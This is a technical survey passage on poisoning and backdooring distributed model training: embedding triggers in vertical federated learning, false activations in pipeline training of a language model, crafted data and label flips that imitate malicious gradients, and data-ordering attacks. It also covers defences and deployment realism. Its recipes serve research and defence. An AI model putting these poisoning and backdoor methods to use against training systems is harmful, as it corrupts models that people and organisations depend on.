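Suppose parties A and B send embeddings with two entries each. The top model adds them, multiplies the sum by the weights (1, −1) and approves a loan if the score is positive. For a reliable customer, A sends (2, −1) and B should send (1, 1), which gives a sum of (3, 0) and a score of 3. B wants the top model to see (−3, 0), so it sends

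(−3, 0) − (2, −1) = (−5, 1).

A's embedding cancels and the score is −3. This is the same trick that defeats the plain mean.

During training, the false vector also affects the backward pass. With the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, the gradient that each party receives grows from about (−0.05, 0.05) to (−0.95, 0.95). A gets the same gradient as B because the server added their embeddings, so A adjusts its bottom model to correct an error that B caused. At a learning rate of 0.1, the top model's first weight also drops from 1 to 0.71, whereas the honest embedding would have raised it slightly.

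B can cancel A's embedding exactly only if it knows that embedding, which A normally sends only to the server. If the server concatenates the embeddings, B can't overwrite A's entries. But the first layer of the top model usually computes weighted sums of all the entries, so B may still be able to offset A's influence if it knows the weights. An attacker with this much knowledge could also leave training alone and attack when the finished model makes predictions, since the parties supply embeddings then too.

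Bai and colleagues designed a backdoor that needs much less information. Their attacker knows one example of the class it wants the model to predict, but not the other party's embeddings, the top model or any other labels. The attacker first works out which other training examples belong to that class. It sends the true embedding for an example and notes the length of the gradient that comes back. The next time the example comes up, it sends the embedding of its known example instead. If the two belong to the same class, the swap barely affects the loss and the gradient stays small; otherwise the gradient grows. On CIFAR-10, 96% of the pictures the attacker assigned to the target class belonged to it.

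The attacker then adds a trigger to the embeddings of some of these examples. It selects the entries that vary most between examples and adds the repeating pattern

0.4 × (+δ, +δ, −δ, −δ, …),

where δ is the average standard deviation of those entries. If δ is 0.5, each selected entry moves by 0.2, which is hard to spot among values that vary this much anyway. During training the attacker randomly drops parts of the pattern and varies its strength, so that the top model doesn't depend on one exact version. Once the top model associates the pattern with the target class, the attacker can add it to any customer's embedding to get that prediction.

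The backdoor worked 98.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 when two parties each held half of every picture and 1% of the training examples were poisoned. Accuracy on clean pictures was 76.9%, compared with 78.3% without the attack. When the server added the embeddings instead of joining them, the success rate was 94.6%. The number of parties had a much larger effect. The success rate was 98.6% with four parties, 65.6% with eight and 23.6% with sixteen, because each attacker held a smaller piece of the picture and guessed labels less accurately. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, the attack still worked 87% of the time with sixteen parties.

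Bai and colleagues also tried putting the trigger into the raw pictures. On CIFAR-10 this worked 95% to 99.7% of the time, matching the trigger in the embedding. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, success ranged from 42% with the smallest trigger to 99% with the largest. Being able to write embeddings directly therefore added little to the trigger in these tests. It matters more for finding the labels, because the attacker has to send one example's embedding in place of another's. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) object in *A Practical Clean-Label Backdoor Attack with Limited Information in Vertical Federated Learning* that attacks based on label inference need a lot of extra information that is hard to get in practice. But a single labelled example is a modest requirement, and a company could probably find one among its own customers.

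It isn't clear whether vertical systems are generally more fragile than horizontal ones. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Decentralized Horizontal and Vertical Federated Learning Architectures*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022) divided a digit-recognition dataset among seven participants, either by rows (horizontal) or by columns (vertical), and attacked both systems with watermarked images and fabricated gradients. Some versions of each attack destroyed the classifier in both systems. When the attacker poisoned only a few samples or gradients, the horizontal system did better. But its participants also passed a complete model from one to the next, so the systems differed in more than how the data was divided.

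### Activations passed between machines

In basic split learning, a client runs the first layers of the network on its data and sends the activations to a server, which runs the remaining layers and returns gradients. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes malicious clients that plant a backdoor through their training data, after which honest clients unknowingly continue to train the manipulated model. A malicious server could also attack through the gradients it returns, but one experiment in the survey found basic split learning resistant to backdoors from the server.

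Pipeline-parallel training, the method behind Agora, extends the idea to a chain of stages that pass activations forward. The last stage computes the loss, and each stage uses the gradient it receives to update its own weights and compute the gradient for the stage before it. A false activation therefore distorts every later stage in the forward pass and then every stage in the backward pass, while a false gradient affects only the earlier stages. A receiving machine can check a vector's size but can't recompute its contents without the previous stage's weights and input.

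*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) modelled an attacker that takes over a random stage in some of the training steps. The attacker either reverses the sign of the activations or sends random noise in place of the gradient. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, tested a wider range of attacks on a language model with 0.6 billion weights. They used 128 machines in 16 stages of eight. The machines in a stage ran the same layers on different text and averaged their weight gradients. Two machines in each attacked stage were malicious, and only a quarter of the malicious machines acted at the same time.

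After 5,000 steps, the loss was 3.82 without an attack. The table gives the loss under attack, with and without the checks that Dolatabadi and colleagues propose.

| What the attacker sends | Activations, no checks | Activations, checks | Gradients, no checks | Gradients, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.83 |
| All ones | 7.78 | 3.82 | 10.63 | 3.82 |
| Random numbers | 7.78 | 3.83 | 9.60 | 3.82 |
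| True values with reversed sign | 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| True values with 1% of signs flipped | 4.67 | 3.83 | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Noise within the normal spread | 7.68 | 3.83 | 4.18 | 3.94 |

The attack with zeros left the model with a loss of 11.76, about what it would get by treating all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary as equally likely. The noise in the last row imitates *A Little Is Enough*, and it did far more damage through activations than through gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that activations are orders of magnitude larger than their gradients, which leaves more room for a disturbance that still looks normal. Reversing the sign of activations, the forward attack from 2023, was among the less damaging attacks.

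### Why comparing participants does not work here

Defences such as the median and Multi-Krum assume that every participant is estimating the same vector. This holds when an attacker invents inputs, because the server still receives ordinary updates, but it fails when parties submit embeddings. The third entry of one party's embedding may reflect shopping habits and the third entry of another's may reflect insurance claims, so a median of the two is meaningless. The server also can't discard a suspicious embedding without losing features that no other party has.

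In a pipeline, different stages run different layers. The eight machines within a stage run the same layers but on different text, and the next stage needs the activations for one particular text. If one machine sends false activations, the correct ones can't be recovered from the median of the other seven. The weight gradients that these eight machines later average are comparable, so the usual aggregation rules can protect that step. But false activations cause honest machines in later stages to compute harmful weight gradients, so a filter on weight gradients may penalize the wrong machine.

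### Checking embeddings and activations

Proposed defences therefore compare a vector with what the same party or stage normally sends. *VFLIP* (2024) proposes to identify and purify poisoned embeddings. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) checks whether embeddings are consistent with prototypes, which are typical embeddings for a class. *SecureSplit* (2026) distinguishes triggers in the raw data from triggers that the attacker adds to the embedding and tunes to avoid detection. The trigger of Bai and colleagues is hard for any such check to detect because it appears only on examples of the correct class and shifts entries by less than half a standard deviation. They report that it survived five existing defences and defences adapted to it.

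For pipelines, Dolatabadi and colleagues place trusted machines called verifiers between the stages and send all traffic through them. Each verifier keeps a running average m of the vectors from its stage:

m(t) = β × m(t−1) + (1 − β) × (mean of the current vectors).

For activations, β is 0.9, so the average changes slowly. The verifier measures how far each new vector is from the previous average in four ways, including the mean absolute difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign. It flags a vector whose distance is unusual compared with recent ones. For example, if the median distance is 10 and the middle half of distances lies between 9 and 11, the starting rule allows a deviation of 1.5 × 2 = 3 and flags anything above 13. The verifier then adjusts the factor of 1.5 to keep false alarms rare. Five violations lead to a ban, though a machine can lower its count by behaving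 well.

A false activation makes honest machines further along look suspicious, so the first verifier to detect it signals later verifiers to ignore anomalies in that batch. In the backward pass, the affected machines receive the stored average gradient instead of the real one. The running average proved essential. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared vectors only with the stage's current mean, 77% of the machines they flagged were honest, and the final loss was 6.25.

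The checks stopped nearly all the damage from activation attacks, and they also caught an attacker that knew the method and tracked the running average. They missed every attack that flipped the signs of gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider this tolerable because undetected attacks do little harm, and they prove that, with a fixed threshold, the harm is limited in proportion to that threshold. But a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means that the model's perplexity, the effective number of equally likely next tokens, is about 19% higher, which is considerable harm from an undetected attack.

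Detection was also less reliable on larger models. In a model with 1.2 billion weights and three malicious machines out of eight per stage, only 37.5% of the machines flagged for sending old activations were malicious, which is no better than picking at random. In a model with 4 billion weights, the verifiers found 69% of the attackers, although the final loss was only 0.05 higher than without an attack.

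The method depends on several conditions that an open network may not meet. The organisers have to run the verifiers themselves, keep the first and last stages in honest hands and begin with a period in which only honest machines take part. Honest machines must also form a majority in every stage. If the organisers assign machines to stages at random, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that this holds with probability at least 1 − ε as long as the number of malicious machines is at most

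dp/2 − p × √((d/2) × ln(p/ε)),

where p is the number of stages and d the number of machines in each. With 100 machines in each of 16 stages and ε = 5%, the formula allows 528 attackers out of 1,600. With eight machines per stage, as in the main experiment, the result is negative, so the proof guarantees nothing. The experiment avoided the problem by placing exactly two attackers in each attacked stage. If 32 attackers had landed at random among the 128 machines, the chance of at least one stage without an honest majority would have been more than 80%.

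Having a second machine repeat every computation avoids these statistical judgements. Lin Lu and colleagues proposed this approach in 2024. Dolatabadi and colleagues say it catches every attack they consider, but it halves the speed of training. The checks that Dolatabadi and colleagues propose keep training at full speed but target attacks that disrupt it, leaving backdoors in pipelines to other defences.

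## The case that poisoned data can do what fabricated gradients do

An attacker who can submit only examples can still choose a gradient, then look for an example that produces it when the trainer computes everything honestly. In linear regression such an example always exists, and the attacker can find it with a line of algebra. In a neural network the attacker has to search, and may find only an example whose gradient is close to the chosen one.

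### An example for any gradient

Linear regression multiplies each entry of an input x by a weight and adds the results, so its prediction is w·x. If the loss is half the squared error, ½(w·x − y)², where y is the label, the gradient is

(w·x − y) × x,

the prediction error times the input. An attacker that wants the gradient to be g picks any number c except zero and submits

x = g/c, with the label y = w·x − c.

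The prediction error is then c, and c × g/c = g.

Suppose the weights are (1, 2) and the attacker wants the gradient g = (3, −4). With c = 1, the input is (3, −4). The model predicts 1 × 3 + 2 × (−4) = −5, so the attacker attaches the label −5 − 1 = −6. The error is −5 − (−6) = 1, so the gradient is (3, −4), as intended.

The choice of c determines which part of the example looks unusual. With c = 10, the input shrinks to (0.3, −0.4), but the label is −10.5 while the model predicts −0.5. With c = 0.1, the label of −50.1 is close to the model's prediction, but the input is (30, −40). The attacker can also choose a target vector large enough to cancel all the honest gradients in a batch, which is how a single fabricated update controls a plain mean.

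The label depends on the current weights, which change after every step. If the model takes one step on this example alone with a learning rate of 0.01, the weights become (0.97, 2.04). The same example then produces a smaller gradient, (2.25, −3), because the model has begun to fit it. An attacker who fabricates updates can send the full gradient every round, but one who poisons data has to replace the example after each step to get the same effect. Someone who hands over a dataset once can't do that, though this may not matter if they only care about the final model.

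### The equivalence theorem

Farhadkhani and colleagues built their 2022 theorem on this idea. In their conference slides, they describe gradient attacks as very harmful but possibly unrealistic, and data poisoning as very realistic but possibly harmless. If both attacks can achieve the same results, neither doubt is a reason to ignore the problem.

The theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which each participant keeps a local model θ and the system maintains a shared model ρ. Training minimises the sum of all participants' losses on their own data, plus a penalty for each local model that differs from the shared one. In the simplest version the penalty is λ‖ρ − θ‖², where λ sets its strength. In each round, each participant sends the gradient of its penalty with respect to the shared model, 2λ(ρ − θ), and the server updates ρ with a gradient step using the sum of these gradients.

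Farhadkhani and colleagues make three main assumptions:

- Every participant's loss is convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl and has no separate valleys where training could get stuck.
- A participant that supplies enough honest data ends up, with high probability, with a local model as close as it likes to the one it prefers, whatever the others submit. They call this condition local PAC* learning.
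- The gradient attack converges, meaning that the fabricated gradients settle on a fixed vector. The learning rate is constant.

Under these assumptions, a gradient attack can bring the shared model to a given target if and only if poisoned data can bring the model arbitrarily close to that target.

One direction is easy, because an attacker with poisoned data can always send the gradients that the data produce. For the other direction, the proof uses an intermediate attack in which the attacker follows the procedure but freezes its local model at a chosen value. Suppose a gradient attack converges to the vector g and brings the shared model to ρ. If the attacker freezes its local model at ρ − g/(2λ), the prescribed gradient formula gives g. The gradients then sum to zero at the same shared model as before, and since the losses are convex, training ends there. To turn the frozen model into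 data, the attacker labels many random inputs with the answers this model would give. The learning condition then guarantees that the system learns a local model close to the frozen one.

Suppose a model has one weight, λ = 1, and nine honest participants whose data hold their local models at +1. An attacker wants the shared weight to be −1. At that weight, each honest participant sends a gradient of 2 × (−1 − 1) = −4, for a total of −36, so the attacker has to send +36. An honestly computed gradient is +36 when the attacker's local model is −19, because 2 × (−1 + 19) = 36. The attacker would also have to send −19 if the shared model were a plain mean of everyone's updates, since the squared penalty makes the shared model the plain mean of the local ones.

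The attacker now needs data that bring its local model to −19. If it submits 100 examples with input 1 and label −19, the shared weight ends at about −0.96, because the penalty still pulls the attacker's local model slightly towards the others. With 1,000 examples, the shared weight ends at −0.996. A single example with input 1 and label −55 would put the weight at exactly −1. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that one example is always enough for linear regression with the squared penalty. In their construction, the size of the input grows with the number of participants and the label grows with the square of that number, so a basic check for outliers could catch the example. The attacker can avoid large inputs by spreading the attack over many examples, but the number of examples also grows with the square of the number of participants.

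The learning condition is more restrictive than it sounds. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that it holds for linear and logistic regression, but their loss sums a participant's examples instead of averaging them, so participants who supply more data have more influence. The condition would fail in a system that limits each participant's influence regardless of how much data they supply. The requirement that the attack converge also excludes attackers who send new noise every round or want to keep training from settling.

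Where the theorem holds, limits on what any defence can achieve against gradient attacks also apply to poisoned data. For example, if F of N participants are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model's distance from the honest average is less than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between two honest participants' models. If 10 of 50 participants are malicious and the honest models are up to 8 units apart, no algorithm can guarantee a distance below 2 units.

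### Turning a gradient attack into images

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the conversion on handwritten digits. Ten honest participants had 6,000 digits each, and an eleventh wanted the shared model to classify every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2 and so on, with 9 as 0. The researchers began with a gradient attack that uses only the shared models and the learning rate. The attacker calculates the total of what the others sent from the last change in the shared model, and assumes they will send the same again. It then sends the gradient that would move the shared model to its target.

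The shared model reached the target with the squared penalty, but the attack failed with an unsquared penalty, λ‖ρ − θ‖, because the gradient of that penalty is never longer than λ, however far away the local model is. The theorem covers both penalties, but it shows only that poisoned data can do as well as fabricated gradients, and with the unsquared penalty the gradients fail too.

Farhadkhani and colleagues then converted the successful attack into a dataset. After computing the frozen local model, they generated images that it rates as about equally likely to be any of the ten digits, and used it to label them. Such images show the most about where the model's decision boundaries lie, whereas random images might have been needed in very large numbers. With 2,000 generated images, the attacker outweighed the 60,000 honest ones.

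These images would have failed a simple check, because some of their pixel values lay outside the valid range. With valid pixels, the attacker needed about 100,000 images in a test against only two honest participants. Training on the poisoned data also converged slowly, so Farhadkhani and colleagues started it close to the model they expected it to reach. In a convex problem, the starting point does not affect where training ends, but the attack could take much longer from an ordinary start.

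Farhadkhani and colleagues also attacked VGG 13, a network that someone else had already trained on CIFAR-10. They kept all its layers fixed except the last, which is a linear classifier and therefore convex. The fixed layers turn each picture into an embedding, and the attacker constructed labelled embeddings that moved the last layer to its target. They acknowledge that this is not quite data poisoning. An attacker that has to submit pictures would still need to find one that the fixed layers turn into the right embedding. They describe this as at least somewhat possible for some networks. A participant that may submit labelled embeddings could skip this step.

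### Vectors that no example can produce

The theorem does not extend to a full deep network. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A participant therefore has no single preferred model for training to recover, so the learning condition fails. The loss is also not convex, so two attacks that end with the same gradient may leave the network with different weights.

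Data poisoning can also be limited within a single step, because the attacker can only produce gradients that come from at least one permitted data point at the current weights. In linear regression, an attacker who may choose any input and label can produce any vector as a gradient, but in a neural network the structure of the layers rules out many vectors.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons. On a single training example, the gradient for each weight is the input's value times the neuron's error signal. The attacker wants gradients of (1, 0) for the first neuron's two weights and (0, 1) for the second neuron's. To get (1, 0), the second input has to be zero, but then the second neuron's gradient for that input is also zero, not 1. No single example can produce this combination, although two examples might.

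The mismatch is much larger in the experiments of Bouaziz and colleagues. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so an attacker can adjust 3,072 numbers, while the researchers' main network has 1.6 million weights. The attacker would need 521 pictures to have as many numbers to set as the network has weights, and even then would not be guaranteed to reach a given vector.

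El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, describe an attacker's options as nested sets. The largest contains all vectors, which are available to someone who fabricates updates. Inside it are the gradients of all conceivable inputs, then those of valid inputs, such as pictures with proper pixel values, and finally those of existing pictures with new labels. A fabricated update therefore gives an attacker strictly more choice in a single step, but poisoned data can be enough if its smaller set contains a vector that does enough damage.

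### Searching for pictures that imitate a malicious gradient

Privacy researchers had already developed a method for this search, called gradient inversion. Someone who sees a participant's gradient tries to reconstruct the pictures behind it by adjusting artificial pictures until their gradient matches. Bouaziz and colleagues applied the same method to gradients that never came from a picture. At every training step, their attacker does the following.

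1. It reads the current weights of the model.
2. It computes gradients on its own collection of similar pictures, to estimate what the honest data will produce.
3. It uses this estimate to design a malicious gradient, as in an ordinary gradient attack.
4. It takes some artificial pictures, computes their gradient at the current weights, and measures how far this is from the goal.
5. It adjusts the pixels to reduce the difference, resets any value outside the valid range to the nearest valid one, and repeats this many times.
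6. It adds the finished pictures to the batch. The trainer computes their gradients honestly and updates the model, and the attacker starts again with the new weights.

The measure in step 4 depends on the attack. *A Little Is Enough* shifts the honest mean by a multiple of the standard deviation, so to imitate it the attacker minimises the squared distance between the pictures' gradient and the shifted mean. In the other two attacks, only the direction of the batch average matters. The attacker tries to point it opposite to the honest gradient in one, so that training increases the loss, and perpendicular to that gradient in the other, so that training stalls.

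In a privacy attack, real pictures produced the gradient, so some data must match it exactly. There may be no data that produces a malicious gradient, so the attacker has to accept the closest match they can find.

### What the imitations achieved

Bouaziz and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes over the data and ran each setting four times. With plain averaging and ordinary gradient descent, pictures imitating *A Little Is Enough* caused training to diverge in three of the four runs when they made up 1% of each batch. Pictures meant to reverse the gradient or make it perpendicular slowed training only slightly at 1%. All the pictures had valid pixel values.

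The attacker's small share may explain why reversal was so weak. If 99% of the batch is honest, the poisoned pictures must have an average gradient more than 99 times as long as the honest one to reverse the total. A fabricated gradient can have any length, but valid pixel values limit how long a picture's gradient can be.

The results changed when the trainer used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. The table gives the best validation accuracy during training with Adam and plain averaging. Accuracy was 67.1% without an attack, and random guessing would give 10%.

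| Attacker share | Reversed gradient, sent directly | Reversed gradient, through pictures | *A Little Is Enough*, sent directly | *A Little Is Enough*, through pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.0% | 66.4% | 10.2% | 66.3% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 66.5% | 10.3% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 63.6% | 10.1% | 65.7% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 61.2% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

The pictures did slow training. The model reached its best accuracy after 4 passes over the data without poisoning, and after 34 when 20% of each batch consisted of pictures meant to reverse the gradient. But when the attacker sent gradients directly, a share of 1% was enough to destroy the model. Adam therefore offers little protection by itself, and it stopped these attacks only because the attacker had to produce the gradients through pictures.

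Adam did not always stop these attacks. Bouaziz and colleagues also attacked a small vision transformer, a more recent type of network, which they trained only with Adam. Pictures meant to reverse the gradient or make it perpendicular reduced this network to guessing, but only at higher attacker shares. The imitation of *A Little Is Enough* had been the most destructive attack on the convolutional network under ordinary gradient descent, but it only slowed the transformer's training.

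Bouaziz and colleagues also tested the Multi-Krum filter, treating each example's gradient as an update and setting the filter to tolerate attackers making up 10% of the batch. At shares up to that limit, the filter let through at most 0.2% of the pictures meant to reverse the gradient, but 91% to 97% of those imitating *A Little Is Enough*. At a share of 5%, the pictures imitating *A Little Is Enough* drastically reduced the model's accuracy. When attackers sent that attack's gradients directly, accuracy was 15% at the same share and 41.7% at a share of 1%. Pictures that got past the filter did not always do damage, and overall Multi-Krum made the model harder to ruin.

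Stricter constraints on the poisoned pictures also weakened the attack. It was strongest when pixels could take any value, weaker when pixel values had to be valid, and weakest when each picture had to stay very close to a real one. A trainer could also limit the damage by keeping the version of the model that scored best on clean validation data. This doesn't repair the training run, but it preserves what the model learned before the attack took hold.

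The results support the claim that poisoned pictures can do the worst thing fabricated gradients can do, which is to make a neural network useless with a small share of the data, but less reliably and in fewer settings. The journal version, published in December 2025, reports the same accuracies and the same three diverging runs, and reaches the same conclusion.

The comparison also gives the poisoner unusual access. To give both attackers the same opportunities, Bouaziz and colleagues let the one submitting pictures read the model's exact weights and make new pictures for every step. In the journal version, they call this a worst case and say it is impractical for now. Searching for these pictures also takes a lot of computation, which kept them from testing larger models and datasets.

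### Changing only the labels

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi let their attacker see the honest gradients, which the attacker of Bouaziz and colleagues had to estimate, but gave it far fewer options. It can only change the labels of some existing pictures. Such an attacker could be a worker paid to label pictures that a company has already chosen.

They derived the best choice of labels for softmax regression, a linear classifier with one row of weights for each class. For an example x, the gradient of the row for a given class is

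(p − t) × x,

where p is the probability the model gives that class, and t is 1 if the label names the class and 0 otherwise. Changing a label from "cat" to "dog" therefore adds x to the gradient of the cat row and subtracts x from that of the dog row. The size of the change is the same however confident the model is.

The attacker wants the batch gradient to point as little as possible in the direction of the honest gradient, Δ. For each example it controls, it calculates how much a new label would help:

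(Δ for the new class − Δ for the old class) · x.

The attack finds the best new label for each example, then changes those with the highest positive scores until it has used up its allowance. If one cat picture scores 1.5 and another scores 0.2, it relabels the first before the second. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that, when the server uses a plain mean, no other choice within the same allowance works better in that step. The proof doesn't cover all of training, since the best choice now may not lead to the most damage later.

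They report that changing only 5% of the labels could lower accuracy or make training unstable, and that chosen labels did substantially more damage than random ones. An attacker can also do more damage if it has access to more examples than it can change. With a batch of 100 and a limit of five changes, an attacker who controls 50 examples can pick the five most harmful, while one who controls only five has to use them all. Earlier comparisons used random label swaps to represent data poisoning, so they understated what even this limited attacker can do.

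Although the rule assumes a plain mean, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also tried it on small neural networks and on servers that used the median or the trimmed mean. On those servers, its effect approached that of *A Little Is Enough*, whose attacker can send any vector. This is stronger evidence for equivalence than the Adam results, but the effects are close partly because the median and trimmed mean also restrict the gradient attacker by rejecting its most extreme vectors.

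### Changing only the order

An attacker who controls the order in which the trainer uses examples can steer gradients without changing any example or label. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described such attacks in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021). The gradients of random batches match the full gradient on average, but an attacker can select batches whose gradients do not.

Suppose a model with one weight learns from 100 numbers, of which 50 are 0 and 50 are 4, by minimizing half the squared error. The best value for the weight is the mean, 2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one number per step, each step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the current number. In random order, the weight hovers around 2. If the attacker puts all the zeros first and all the fours last, the weight ends at 3.98, even though every number appears exactly once and every gradient is correct.

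In a larger model, the attacker can compute each example's gradient and assemble a batch whose average resembles a malicious gradient. It can choose from a huge number of combinations, but a batch average can never be longer than the longest gradient in the batch, so the attacker can't produce the enormous vectors that overwhelm a plain mean. It can compensate by controlling every example in the batch, whereas an ordinary data poisoner controls a small share.

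Choosing the order of the training data requires access to the software that feeds data to the model, or to the machine it runs on, which someone who only publishes a web page doesn't have. But in federated learning, each participant decides the order of its own data. It could send an update that no random order would be likely to produce and still show that all its examples were genuine, which makes it harder to prove that a participant trained honestly.

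### How much carries over to central training

An outsider who contributes data to central training usually delivers it once, cannot see the weights and cannot control when the trainer uses each example. For linear and logistic regression, a dataset delivered in advance can still match a converging gradient attack, because the theorem concerns the final weights. The attacker needs a good estimate of how strongly the honest data will counteract the poisoned data, and must be able to submit enough examples, or sufficiently extreme ones.

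The same applies when a company takes a finished network and trains only a new last layer on contributed data, provided the attacker can find real inputs with the right embeddings. If the fixed layers come from a public model, the attacker can at least run the search on their own computer.

The evidence for training a whole neural network is much weaker. The attack by Bouaziz and colleagues requires knowing the current weights and adding data to every batch, and outsiders can do neither when a company trains privately on a fixed dataset. A picture made for one set of weights may produce a very different gradient a few steps later. Systems that keep learning from their users' activity, such as recommendation systems, are closer to the experimental conditions because an attacker can keep sending new data. But the attacker would still have to guess the weights, perhaps by training a separate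 model, and Bouaziz and colleagues left that case for future work.

Matching gradients works in central training if the goal is narrow enough. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues (2020) made almost invisible changes to a small fraction of the training pictures so that their gradients pointed in the same direction as a malicious example's. A network trained from scratch on the poisoned training set then misclassified a particular, unaltered test picture. This worked on the full ImageNet collection, and the attacker prepared the pictures without knowing the network's random starting weights.

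Changing a model's answer for one picture is far easier than ruining the model for all pictures. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, earlier attempts to ruin neural networks with data supplied only once either lowered accuracy only slightly or required poisoning at least 80% of the training data.

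## The case that real deployments leave these attacks little room

Most experiments on fabricated updates gave the attacker a large part of the federation. The attacker controlled about 17% of the participants in the PoisonedFL experiments and usually 20% in the XFED experiments. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) object that nobody could control so much of a real federation of phones. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach a 25% share. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, and the other two had designed the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks. They conclude that large production systems are highly robust to availability attacks, even with defences that require little computation, but their experiments do not cover backdoors.

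### How often an attacker gets a turn

If 0.1% of the devices in a phone network are corrupt and the server picks 1,000 at random for each round, it picks 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 corrupt device on average. The chance that it picks none is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

About 26% of rounds have two or more. If only 0.01% of devices are corrupt, 90% of rounds have none.

Random selection especially hinders attacks that need several rounds in a row. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, calculate that a device with a 10% chance of selection in each round has a one in 100,000 chance of being selected for five consecutive rounds. They also doubt that an attacker could wait for the honest updates before writing its own, because waiting for the slowest honest device might make it miss the server's deadline.

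Sampling offers no such protection when ten hospitals train a model together, because all ten take part in every round and one corrupt hospital therefore supplies 10% of the updates.

### Why the attacker's share might be tiny

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attackers by whether they fabricate updates or poison data, whether they can see the model, and whether they can adapt during training. They consider two of the eight combinations realistic. In one, the attacker poisons the data on some phones once, before training, and never sees the model. This doesn't require breaking into the phone's software, so they allow the attacker up to 0.1% of devices. In the other, the attacker breaks into the software, reads the current model whenever the server picks one of its phones, and writes a new update each time, which can be any vector. They allow this attacker 0.01% of devices, a tenth as many.

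The argument is mostly about money. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, rent an existing network of hijacked phones, or compromise a popular app. They would then have to evade Google's malware scanner and device checks, and pay engineers to keep up with frequent changes to the training software. Someone with that much control over people's phones could make money more directly by stealing bank logins. An insider at an app company might control more than 10% of the participating phones, but would probably also control the server and so have no need to poison updates.

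The percentages are estimates. Shejwalkar and colleagues took them from surveys and from discussions among specialists, including a Google workshop in 2020, and did not count corrupt devices in any live system.

The cost also depends on which model the attacker targets. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a Japanese language model for Gboard that had 35.5 million devices available during training. A 0.01% share of those is 3,550 phones, which would cost about $89,000 at $25 each. The same share of a billion installations is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million. The hardware would cost even less than $89,000 for an attack on a less widely spoken language. These figures exclude the software work.

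### What the attacks did at these shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attackers who poison data and attackers who fabricate updates, using handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 and shopping records. Participants' example counts are hidden from the server, so the researchers strengthened the data-poisoning attack by giving each corrupt participant 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples. Honest participants had about 20 each in the character task and 50 in CIFAR-10. To fabricate an update, the attacker trained its copy of the model to increase the loss, then rescaled the change to get it past the defence. If the server just averaged the updates, the attacker could multiply the change by a huge number, such as 10^20.

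The table gives the accuracy they report for the plain mean.

| Task | Participants | Picked per round | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% | Fabricated updates, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's detailed results don't match the first row. They give a loss of about 2 points from fabricated updates and 5 from poisoned data, instead of 10 and 2.

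At these shares, neither attacker lowered accuracy by more than 1 point against Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or a simple limit on the length of each update. Even when 1% of participants were corrupt, most losses stayed below 1 point. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran the strongest fabricated updates for 5,000 rounds at a share of 0.1% to see whether slow poisoning would add up. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while accuracy under the length limit fell by less than 5 points. Capping the number of examples each participant could use made data poisoning nearly harmless on characters and CIFAR-10, even under a plain mean.

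Attacks can do much more damage when a larger share of devices is corrupt. Mouri and colleagues simulated 10,000 devices, with 100 picked per round, and tested XFED and other attacks at shares from 1% to 30%. In tests on shopping records with a filter called SignGuard as the defense, the loss in accuracy rose from about 22 points with 5% of devices corrupt to 73 points with 20%. Even the smallest share they tested was a hundred times the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume an attacker who fabricates updates could control.

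### Why the plain-mean result depends on small rounds

Shejwalkar and colleagues say that plain averaging is robust because many rounds contain no attacker. In their character task, the server picked 50 participants per round, so with 0.01% of participants corrupt, a corrupt one appeared about once every 200 rounds. In the other two tasks, one appeared about once every 400 rounds. The model could therefore learn for hundreds of rounds before the first attack. In the CIFAR-10 federation, 0.01% would be a tenth of a participant, so the simulation presumably fixed how often corrupt updates appeared.

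Their measure of accuracy also favours the defender, because they record the best accuracy the model reaches in any round. If an attacker destroys the model in round 300, they still report the best accuracy it reached before then. A provider that saves earlier versions could recover that accuracy, but training could not continue for long if the attacker kept returning.

Real rounds can be much larger, and the Gboard run for Japanese used 6,500 devices in each. If 0.01% of devices were corrupt, the server would pick at least one of them in 48% of rounds, and almost certainly within the first ten rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that a single fabricated update can ruin a plain mean and that picking more participants strengthens this attack. Their claim that plain averaging withstands realistic attackers therefore does not apply to rounds of this size.

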